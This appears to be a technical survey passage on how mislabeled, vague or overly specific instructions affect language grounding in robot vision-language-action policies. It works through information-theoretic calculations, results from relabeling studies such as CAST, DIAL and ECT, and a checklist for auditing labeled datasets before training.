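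The researchers tested this on 50 RoboTwin-IF scenes, each with two instructions, but gave the models demonstrations of only one instruction per scene. Without the extra training, OpenWAM succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the demonstrated instructions and 7.6% on the others. With the extra training, it succeeded in 97.6% and 54.4%. A policy that ignored its instruction could not score well on both, so this is clear evidence of grounding.

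In an experiment with a real robot, the researchers trained three models on recordings of the robot pressing only a red button, with green and blue buttons also on the table. After the additional training, each model pressed the correct button in all ten trials in which it was told to press the green or blue one.

In those recordings, the instruction provided no information about the action, but the models still learned to follow it because the extra loss trained them to use it. The motion for pressing one button also worked for the others. Placing objects was harder, since marking the right place in an image does not teach the robot a motion it has never practiced. In the RoboTwin-IF scenes, OpenWAM reached 71.2% on undemonstrated picking instructions and 37.6% on undemonstrated placing instructions.

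## What wrong labels do to the policy

A model that labels thousands of recordings will mislabel some, and behavior cloning trains the policy on wrong labels the same way as on correct ones. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the errors correlate with the scene.

### Four ways for a label to be wrong

| Error | Label | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | "pick up the bowl" | It picked up the mug |
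| Wrong motion | "open the drawer" | It closed the drawer |
| Wrong relation between motion and scene | "turn left toward the chair" | It turned left, away from the chair |
| Infeasible counterfactual | "take the door on the right" | The synthesized ending runs into the door frame |

Glossop and colleagues measured how often CAST's navigation labels were wrong. Eleven judges each checked 20 hindsight and 20 counterfactual labels, 440 in all. A label passed only if its objects were in the scene and it correctly described both the motion and how the motion related to those objects. For a counterfactual label, the new ending also had to avoid a collision. About 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual labels passed.

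Gemini was good at recognizing landmarks and describing how the robot moved, but it made most of its errors in relating the motion to the landmarks. In one hindsight label, it described the robot as moving along a path toward a building, when the robot had left the path to get there. In counterfactual labels, the same weakness led to endings in which the robot would probably hit something.

The counterfactual labels did better despite the extra requirement. With 220 labels of each kind, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it may well be real. Counterfactual labels are probably easier to get right, because CAST produces each counterfactual ending to match a single simple command, while a hindsight label has to fit a whole recorded trajectory.

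Labels that only name a destination are easier still to get right. For *EgoWalk* (2025), a navigation dataset, experts found no fault with 99.1% of 747 labels that a VLM wrote from short video clips. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026), which used videos of people handling objects, also found that motion was the hardest part to label. The VLM's instructions were correct 96.7% of the time and its grasp labels 96.4%, but its movement labels only 82.4%.

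A model's high labeling accuracy can also depend on an instruction that a person wrote. For *InstructVLA* (2025), GPT-4o wrote captions, instructions and questions from three images of each recording. It scored 95.4% when its prompt included the original human instruction and 45.0% when it did not, with half credit for minor errors. Its common mistakes were ignoring what the images showed, reversing the order of events and inventing objects, and it once mistook the robot's arm for a bread roll. The 95.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would label recordings that have no instruction.

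### How much information survives

Suppose that, in the dataset with half mug and half bowl recordings, a random 30% of the labels name the wrong object. Among the recordings labeled "pick up the mug", the robot then takes the mug in 70% and the bowl in 30%. The uncertainty that remains about the action is

H(a | l, o) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The scene alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. When 30% of the labels are swapped, knowing the label still leaves about 0.88 bits, so I(a; l | o) is about 0.12 bits, 88% less than with correct labels.

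| Labels swapped | I(a; l \| o) | More probable action under "pick up the mug" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | Take the mug |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | Take the mug |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | Take the mug |
| 50% | 0 bits | Neither |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | Take the bowl |
| 100% | 1 bit | Take the bowl |

Swapping all the labels brings the information back to 1 bit, but a policy trained on them does the opposite of what the user asks.

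When 30% of the labels are wrong, the policy with the lowest loss gives the correct action a probability of 0.7. A robot that always takes its most probable action would then follow the instruction every time, and one that samples from the probabilities would follow it 70% of the time.

This helps explain how CAST could improve navigation even though almost a third of its counterfactual labels failed the check. Many of CAST's errors are also milder than a swap. The label about the path gives the wrong route but still names the building the robot went to. Cideron and colleagues found that relabeling still helped their agent when each attribute in a label had an 80% chance of being swapped, although the agent also benefited from correct rewards for its original instructions.

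Noise makes the data less effective against a shortcut because it lowers the total gain in prediction that Marty and colleagues' rule depends on. If each recording involves one choice between the mug and the bowl, 1,000 correct labels provide a total gain of 1,000 bits. Swapping 30% of them lowers the total to about 119 bits. Removing the 300 mislabeled recordings would raise it to 700 bits, so a good filter can help even though it discards data.

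### Errors that follow the scene

Random swaps are fairly benign errors. Suppose instead that the robot picks up the mug in 70% of recordings and the bowl in 30%, but the captioning model labels every recording with the scene's usual task, "pick up the mug". Then 30% of the labels are wrong.

| Labels | Label accuracy | I(a; l \| o) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| 30% swapped at random | 70% | 0.10 bits |
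| Always "pick up the mug" | 70% | 0 bits |

Labels that depend only on the scene are as accurate as the randomly swapped ones, but they provide no information about the action. Every training example from this view is labeled "pick up the mug", even though the robot moves toward the bowl in three out of ten. The captioning model has recreated a dataset with one instruction per scene, which leads to the vision shortcut.

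An overall accuracy figure can't show this problem. Reporting accuracy separately for common and uncommon tasks would show it, since accuracy in this example is 100% for the mug and 0% for the bowl. Glossop and colleagues do not break down their results this way.

Wrong labels can also do harm when the scene already identifies the task. With correct labels, a network can predict the action from the scene, the instruction or both. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the scene still predicts the action every time, but the instruction predicts it only 70% of the time. On the mislabeled examples, training penalizes a policy that follows the instruction.

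An experiment by Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, fits this explanation. They gave 30% of LIBERO's demonstrations the wrong task label. In one version, the wrong label came from a similar-looking demonstration of another task. In the other, the mislabeled demonstrations in each task came from a single cluster of similar ones. They then trained SmolVLA on the data, with and without first removing demonstrations whose labels looked wrong.

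| Test | Corrupted labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, usual instructions: success | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-Object scenes, another object named: success | 15.0% | 30.9% |
| The same: grasped the named object | 28.3% | 41.4% |
| The same: grasped the usual object | 40.3% | 14.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal, usual instructions: success | 58.7% | 77.5% |

On the usual LIBERO-Object test, the corrupted labels seemed harmless. When the instruction named another object in the same scene, filtering doubled the success rate. The 95% confidence intervals, from three training runs each, were 6% to 24% without filtering and 26% to 36% with it. Three other filters, including one adapted from DIAL, reached 25% to 31% on this test, so the benefit doesn't depend on one filter. Holk and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained on the original, correct labels, so it's unclear how much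 of the damage filtering repaired.

### DIAL with more labels and fewer

Xiao and colleagues varied how many of CLIP's suggestions DIAL kept as labels, and keeping more of them introduced more errors. The fourth column below estimates the share of all training labels that were correct, assuming that the original commands and human descriptions all were.

| Selection rule | New labels | New labels that were true | All labels that were true | Success |
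|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per recording | 80,000 | 68.0% | 85% | 50.0% |
| Best 3 per recording | 240,000 | 65.3% | 74% | 48.8% |
| Best 10 per recording | 800,000 | 57.0% | 61% | 35.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 77% | 40.0% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 90% | 60.0% |
| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 96% | 56.3% |

Training on ten labels per recording gave a success rate of 35.0%, compared with 60.0% for the smaller set of 38,516 selected labels, a gap of about three standard errors. The larger set did no better than training without DIAL (42.5%), although it contained about 17 times as many true labels as the smaller set. For one recording of a green can going into a white bowl, CLIP's ten best candidate labels included ones for a silver can, a blue can and a Red Bull can.

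Accuracy alone does not explain these results. Using one label per recording was 68.0% accurate, almost the same as the 38,516 selected labels, but gave a lower success rate, 50.0%. The difference in success rate is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The accuracy figures are also rough, because judges rated the candidates for just 50 recordings, which gives the 68.0% a standard error of about 7 points.

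The number of new labels may matter because, if training samples all labels evenly, a larger set with the same accuracy makes the more reliable original labels a smaller share of the training mix. Success matches the estimated share of true labels in the whole mix better than it matches the accuracy of the new labels. The two settings with the highest shares of true labels did best, and the setting with the lowest share did worst.

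But adding more new labels also reduces the share of human descriptions, from 4.5% of all labels in the best setting to 0.6% in the worst. Xiao and colleagues never varied accuracy while holding the number of labels fixed, so their sweep can't separate the effect of false labels from the effect of a smaller share of human ones.

### Confidence thresholds and recorded motion

A confidence threshold, like the one in DIAL's best setting, helps only if confident labels are more often true. CLIP's less confident labels were less often true. Its first choice was true for 68% of the recordings, and its twentieth for 20%.

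A confidence threshold can also remove the most useful recordings. If the labeling model assigns high confidence to the usual task (the mug) and low confidence to the unusual one (the bowl), the threshold will keep the mug labels and drop most of the bowl labels. The remaining labels are more accurate overall but carry less information about the action.

The robot's recorded motion provides a way to check labels without interpreting images. In CAST, Gemini compares its hindsight labels with simple commands computed from that motion. If the robot turned left, Gemini should discard "Move down the hallway on the right". This pass removed about 80% of the labels. The remaining labels can still describe the wrong relation to the scene, because "turn left toward the chair" and "turn left away from the chair" both match the command "turn left". That may be why the judges found this to be the main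 fault.

Motion data can also help a model write the label. In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata, 2025), GPT-4V captioned 22 simulated recordings of opening a door or moving a cereal box into one of four bins. In the door task, it recognized the object and the action equally well with and without joint and gripper readings, but with them it added directions such as "downward". In the cereal box task, it identified the correct bin more often with the readings. The study is small and did not train a policy on the captions. *Action Intent as a Bridge* uses rules to compute the movement labels for its robot data from recorded coordinates, without a VLM.

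Holk and colleagues combine camera images with motion data. For each recording, their filter does the following:

1. It finds the 30 most similar recordings according to each camera and according to the robot's motion, and notes their task labels.
2. It also compares the recording with the average recording of each task.
3. It combines these results into a probability for each task, giving more weight to sources that point clearly to one task.
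4. If the most probable task differs from the label, it flags the label as wrong and suggests the other task.

This filter needs a fixed list of tasks with several recordings each, so it does not yet work with free-form captions. It also relies on correct labels for most of the recordings similar to the one being checked. If a captioning model had labeled every bowl recording "pick up the mug", the similar recordings would have the same wrong label and the filter would miss the error.

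On a real robot, correcting wrong labels worked better than deleting the recordings, which still show useful movements. Holk and colleagues changed 30% of the labels in a set of 1,260 demonstrations and trained π0.5 on the result. It succeeded in 73.8% of 80 trials without filtering, 78.8% after they removed the flagged recordings, and 90.0% when they instead relabeled those recordings with the suggested labels. Only the gain from correction over no filtering is clearly larger than chance, at about 2.7 standard errors. Removal lowered success at placing objects, the hardest step, from 50% to 40%, while correction raised it to 65%.

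### Letting the model answer "nothing"

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues let the captioning model decline to write a label, so that it need not invent a task for an accidental movement. They use hindsight relabeling while a VLA learns from its own attempts through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The policy attempts an instruction eight times. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.
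2. If fewer than 80% of the attempts succeed, a VLM watches a video of one failure and receives a list of the objects in the scene. It writes an instruction for what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the gripper never visibly touched an object.
3. In a separate query, the VLM judges whether each of the eight attempts completed the new instruction. The reward is 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure.
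4. The policy trains on the attempts under both instructions, each with its own rewards.

In behavior cloning, an attempt with a wrong label is treated as a correct demonstration. Here, the second query can filter out the wrong label. If the VLM scores all eight attempts as failures at the new instruction, they get the same reward and the label has no effect. But the check isn't fully independent, because the same model answers both queries. In one example, the VLM labeled an attempt "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl", which appears to be a hallucination.

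Xu and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time on LIBERO-PRO's Goal suite, using tasks that differed from the ones the policy had learned in the same scenes. Learning slowed when they removed the VLM's option to answer "Nothing", its option to answer "unsure", or the object list it received. Attempts in which the robot touched nothing became positive examples when "Nothing" was unavailable, and ambiguous videos received a definite reward that could be wrong when "unsure" was unavailable.

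They also separated the new instructions from the new rewards. One variant reworded the original instruction and kept its rewards, and another kept the original instruction but let the VLM assign the rewards. Both did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO. Random rewards also helped little, so the benefit did not come merely from giving failed groups unequal rewards.

The most informative control shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts and left the movements and rewards unchanged. Success on the task "close the microwave" was 0%, compared with 94% when the instructions matched the behavior. Matching instructions were therefore essential on this task, but almost all the labels in this control were wrong, so it does not measure the effect of the 30% or 40% error rates found in CAST.

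The full method reached GRPO's final performance on LIBERO-PRO with about a fifth as many attempts, averaged over four suites and four training runs. This reduces robot time, but the VLM took about two and a half minutes per training step on eight H100 GPUs.

In a real-robot experiment, the task was to put a green container in a bowl. The initial policy never succeeded and often grasped a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. After 160 training attempts, the policy succeeded 56% of the time with relabeling and 22% with GRPO alone, based on one training run each. Relabeling turned the mistaken grasps into examples of "pick up the tape", which may have helped the policy connect words with objects. The success rates don't establish this, because a policy that ignored the instruction and always put the green container in the bowl would score just as well.

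## Labels that are true but uninformative

If a robot picks up the mug in half of its recordings and the bowl in the other half, "move the object" is an accurate label for every recording but gives no information about which object to take. A filter for wrong labels will keep it. The same problem arises when anyone could write the label from the opening image alone, or when a new label only rewords an old one.

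### A sentence that fits both tasks

Suppose an annotator replaces a random 30% of the correct labels in this scene with "move the object". The other 70% still name the mug or the bowl and leave no uncertainty about the action, while the generic label leaves 1 bit:

H(a | l, o) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 bits

The scene alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. If 30% of the labels are vague, I(a; l | o) is 0.7 bits, compared with about 0.12 bits if 30% name the wrong object. Vague labels remove less information because the policy can tell them apart from the specific ones, and "pick up the mug" still always means the robot picked up the mug. If every label is "move the object", the information falls to 0.

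When a labeling model can't identify which object the robot took, it should output a vague label instead of a guess. Suppose this happens in 60% of the recordings, and that the robot is equally likely to take either of two objects. Random guesses would make 30% of all labels wrong, and the labels would carry an average of 0.12 bits of information about which object was taken. Writing "move the object" for those recordings would raise the average to 0.4 bits.

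This calculation assumes that the vague labels are equally common for both objects. If annotators always write "pick up the mug" but describe many bowl recordings as "move the object", each sentence still appears with only one object, so I(a; l | o) stays at 1 bit. But the policy learns that "move the object" means the bowl.

### Placeholders and repeated commands in public data

Vague labels are common in data that individuals upload. *SmolVLA* (2025) trains a model on 481 public datasets with 22,900 recordings in total. It reports finding placeholders such as "task desc", commands such as "Hold" or "Up", and datasets with no instructions. For each dataset, the paper gives a small VLM representative frames and the original instruction, and asks for a short sentence describing the action.

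Replacing "task desc" with "put the cube in the box" gives the policy real words to learn from, but the policy may not need them to choose an action. The datasets average about 48 recordings each. If every recording in a dataset gets the same sentence, and the desk and camera angle reveal which dataset an image comes from, the policy can infer the sentence from the image. The sentence then adds no information about the action within that dataset.

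Larger datasets often repeat the same instructions. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues) counted the distinct instructions in five datasets used to train VLAs. In each, fewer than 2% of the instructions were unique, largely because operators recorded many trials of the same command.

| Dataset | Instructions counted | Distinct instructions | Share | Distinct words |
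|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Bridge | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |

In ALFRED, a more language-focused dataset of household instructions, 79.9% of the instructions were unique. The shares in the table are not quite comparable. RT-1 has far fewer than 3.7 million recordings, so its count probably includes each instruction once per time step, whereas LIBERO's appears to include it once per recording.

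Repetition alone doesn't cause the vision shortcut, although Hou and Zhao cite this audit to explain why models learn to ignore language. LIBERO-Goal has only ten distinct instructions for about 500 demonstrations, or 2%, but its instructions provide 3.32 bits of information given the opening view. Unique wording also wouldn't add any information to the mug-only dataset.

The audit's counts of verbs and objects are more relevant. In RT-1's instructions, "banana" often appears with "pick" and never with "move". If the robot only ever picks up the banana, the verb adds no information once the label names the object. Wanna and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data may eventually learn to ignore the command. But they acknowledge that they did not compare the text with the scenes or the robot's movements, so the audit can't show how many tasks were possible in each scene.

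### Labels that anyone could write from the first image

The label "A red mug stands to the left of a white bowl" is true and specific, but it describes only what the camera already shows, so it doesn't help the policy choose between the two objects. The name of the scene's usual task is just as uninformative if the robot always performs that task there.

A general inequality covers these labels. Suppose a person or a model writes a new label l′ from the opening image o and the old instruction l, without seeing what the robot did. Then

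I(a; l′ | o) ≤ I(a; l | o)

When a new label l′ is written from only the image and the original instruction l, any information it gives about the action beyond what the image shows must come from l. By the data processing inequality, processing a message can't add information about its source. This applies to vague substitutes, scene descriptions and rewordings. To add information about the action, the writer has to see the recorded motion, as in hindsight relabeling, or someone has to supply a new action.

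This limit applies to the rephrasing step in TREAD, where Kuramshin and colleagues give the VLM only the original instruction and the first frame of a clip. If the instruction is "pick up the mug" and two mugs are in view, these inputs don't show which one the robot took, so adding "next to the laptop" would be a guess.

Rewording instructions does make a policy more tolerant of new phrasing. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports training a small VLA on 800 wordings of 40 instructions. Without the rewordings, the model's score for language changes on LIBERO-Plus fell from 86.9% to 74.6%, while its scores for the six other kinds of change stayed about the same.

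Paraphrasing the labels doesn't seem to change how much the policy relies on the instruction. After Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions, paraphrasing an instruction lowered the success rate by 4.0 points, down from 36.8 before. Given another task's instruction, the policy never completed the original task, before or after this training. It already depended on the instruction because ten tasks shared one scene. By contrast, Glossop and colleagues' hindsight-only policy largely ignored language even though its labels were varied.

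An uninformative label can still raise success, as scene captions did for Kim and colleagues, without telling the policy which task to perform.

### Comparing vague and specific labels

The ideal experiment would use recordings of several tasks in each scene, replace some of the specific labels with "move the object", and run a same-scene test on the resulting policies. None of the following studies does this, so conclusions about how vague labels affect grounding rely mostly on the calculation above.

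The closest study of this problem is *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated grid world with 20 household tasks. Each task had instructions at several levels of detail, from single steps to broad goals. A VLM could predict the coarse instructions from the image more easily than the fine ones (a loss of 0.047 compared with 0.078). Removing the instructions lowered success by 36.3 points for policies trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones.

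Huang and colleagues conclude that coarse instructions lead to vision-dominated policies. This fits the information argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The coarse-trained policies succeeded 12.8% of the time without instructions, which implies about 33% with them, so removing the instructions eliminated more than half of their successes. During a task, a program reads the simulator's state and picks the next instruction, so removing the fine instructions also removes detailed information about progress. Huang and colleagues also vary how finely an instruction divides a task into steps, and deliberately leave out vagueness as a separate factor.

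They also found that training on a mixture of detail levels made policies more dependent on language, and they suggest this is because the mixture makes instructions harder to predict from the image. That can't be the whole explanation, since it is also hard to predict which of five wordings of "pick up the mug" will be used, yet the choice of wording gives the policy no information about what to do.

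*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) measures behavior more directly. It compares a policy trained on subtask labels with one trained on labels at several levels of detail, giving both six movement commands in 12 RoboCasa scenes. The first policy complied with "move the arm down" 11.1% of the time, and the second 77.8%. For "move the arm back", the rates were 2.8% and 44.4%. These differences are large, but each policy was trained only once, and the first may simply have been unfamiliar with such commands. The test also checked only the direction of movement, not whether the robot completed a task.

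The comparison by Hu and colleagues is still the most relevant one on real robots, although the mix of recordings changed along with the labels. Kim and colleagues changed only the captions, but they measured task success.

A generic instruction is harmless if another input identifies the target. In *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, Staley, Pyles and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 with the constant prompt "Pick the object and place it." and colored the target green and the destination blue in the camera images. This model succeeded in 31% of simulated trials, compared with 27% for a version trained with full instructions and ordinary images. With extra objects nearby, the rates were 20% and 11%. The colors supplied the information missing from the prompt, so a detailed instruction would have been redundant. Staley and colleagues did not test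 the generic prompt without the colors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the vague wording.

### When the instruction alone selects the motion

Labels can also be too specific. If each label were the recording's serial number, I(a; l | o) would reach its maximum, H(a | o), but the policy could memorize which motion goes with which number.

Ordinary sentences can work the same way, as they seem to have done for π0 in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A second quantity measures this risk:

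I(a; o | l) = H(a | l) − H(a | o, l)

Conditional mutual information measures how much the scene helps predict the action once the instruction is known. If it is zero, the policy can choose its motion from the instruction without checking where the objects are. In the table below, the robot reaches either left or right, and the listed combinations are equally common.

| Recordings | Information from the instruction, scene known | Information from the scene, instruction known | Shortcut that fits the data |
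|---|---|---|---|
| Mug always left, bowl always right; either requested | 1 bit | 0 bits | Link each sentence to a side |
| Mug on either side, bowl opposite; only the mug requested | 0 bits | 1 bit | Always fetch the mug |
| Mug always left on one table, bowl always right on another; one request per table | 0 bits | 0 bits | Use either input alone |
| Mug on either side, bowl opposite; either requested | 1 bit | 1 bit | Neither input is enough alone |

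*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, from September 2026, examines this problem in versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The researchers changed the instruction or the objects' positions in 381 trials and compared the robot's behavior with the training demonstrations. π0.5 followed a familiar behavior in 69% of trials. It usually repeated the original task (52%), but sometimes performed another training task (15%) or combined parts of several. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27% of trials. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar behavior in 73% of trials and was correct or nearly correct in 14%.

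These policies did respond to language, but new wording could trigger the wrong memorized task. When several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction were changed at once, π0.5 carried out a different training task in 21 of 30 trials.

The policy, π0.5, used the camera to guide its reach rather than blindly replaying movements, but it had tied the instruction to a place instead of an object. In the Object suite, the researchers kept the instruction and swapped the named object with another one. In 25 of 30 trials, π0.5 still went for whatever was in the usual place. When they instead moved the target by 10 cm, it usually adjusted its reach. When they did both, it followed the wrong object to its shifted position and picked it up in all nine trials.

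The study also corrects for an error in LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation code, which gave policies the original instruction even when the test reworded it or changed the task. When the task changed, the code still scored policies on the new one. This error may partly explain the near-collapse that Zhou and colleagues reported under task changes. With the correct instructions, π0.5 succeeded on 11% to 53% of changed-task trials, depending on the suite, compared with 92% to 99% on the original tasks.

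More demonstrations of the same kind did not help. When the training set was increased from a quarter of LIBERO's demonstrations to all of them, success with swapped objects or changed tasks was still at least 34 points lower than on the original tasks.

### Changing the scene under a fixed instruction

The remedy in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), is the reverse of CAST. It keeps the instruction and changes the scene and the action:

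1. A program mirrors a simulated scene or shifts its objects, and transforms the gripper's recorded path to match.
2. The robot follows the new path in the new scene. ECT keeps the recording only if the robot completes the task.
3. Training puts each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same update, so the policy has to fit both actions for one instruction.

With three training runs per method, ECT raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. The new demonstrations alone brought it to 56%, so they account for most of the gain. Success on changed tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%, which makes sense because ECT adds no new instructions.

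The real-robot results are stronger. Four objects stood on a table with a box, and the instruction named one to put in the box. Both training sets had 400 demonstrations, but one used a single layout and the other used four. With the objects in new positions, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. The policy trained on four layouts succeeded in 30, or 35 with paired training. A policy that ignored the instruction could succeed in at most a quarter of these trials, so the four-layout results are clear evidence of grounding. The single-layout policy succeeded in all 40 trials on its original layout, so its problem showed up only when the objects were moved.

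The changed scenes must also look different from the originals. An early version of ECT mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, which changed the required motion but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The policy now had two different actions for the same instruction and nearly the same view, as it would with a generic label. Mirroring the scenes from left to right avoided the problem.

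ECT also left some words uninformative. Every instruction in LIBERO-Spatial names a black bowl, so the object's name never affects the action in that suite. After ECT, π0.5 still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else. When the instruction gave a new destination, the policy completed the original placement in only 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But abandoning the original placement did not mean it could perform the new one, since its success rate on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks for this suite stayed at 22%.

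### A check to run before training

The two information measures suggest a practical check of any labeled dataset. For similar observations, different labels should go with different actions, and each label should recur across scenes where it requires different actions. In practice, this means the following:

1. **Group recordings by opening view.** If the robot did only one thing in a group, no relabeling of those recordings can make the instruction necessary there. The group needs another behavior.
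2. **Compare labels within each group.** If recordings of different behaviors share a label, the label is generic in that scene, even if it would be specific elsewhere. Count rewordings of one task as a single label.
3. **Group recordings by label.** Each label should appear in visibly different scenes that require different motions. Ten scenes with the mug in the same place don't count as variety.
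4. **Repeat this for parts of the label.** The object, destination and verb should each vary while the others stay the same. LIBERO-Spatial's black bowl fails this step.

The check is consistent with the results above. LIBERO-Goal passes the second step because its ten tasks have different labels, but fails the third because the objects stay in nearly the same places. π0.5 succeeded in 96% of trials on those tasks, but in 34% after the objects swapped positions. The single-layout robot data has the same weakness, unlike the four-layout data.

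A model could automate part of this work. Lian and colleagues train LangForce with the following ratio, which could also score labels before training:

log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o)

The ratio measures how much easier the label is to predict once the action is known. Its average over the dataset is I(a; l | o). It is zero for a scene description and for a label that fits every action equally well. But a serial number would score highly, so the third step is still necessary.

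The hardest part is deciding which observations count as similar. If the groups are too broad, they mix scenes with objects in different places, and a good label can look generic because it goes with several motions. If the groups are too narrow, each recording ends up in its own group. Long captions make it similarly hard to decide which labels match. FineVLA's descriptions will rarely repeat exactly, so one would first have to extract the target, destination and manner of movement from each and compare those.
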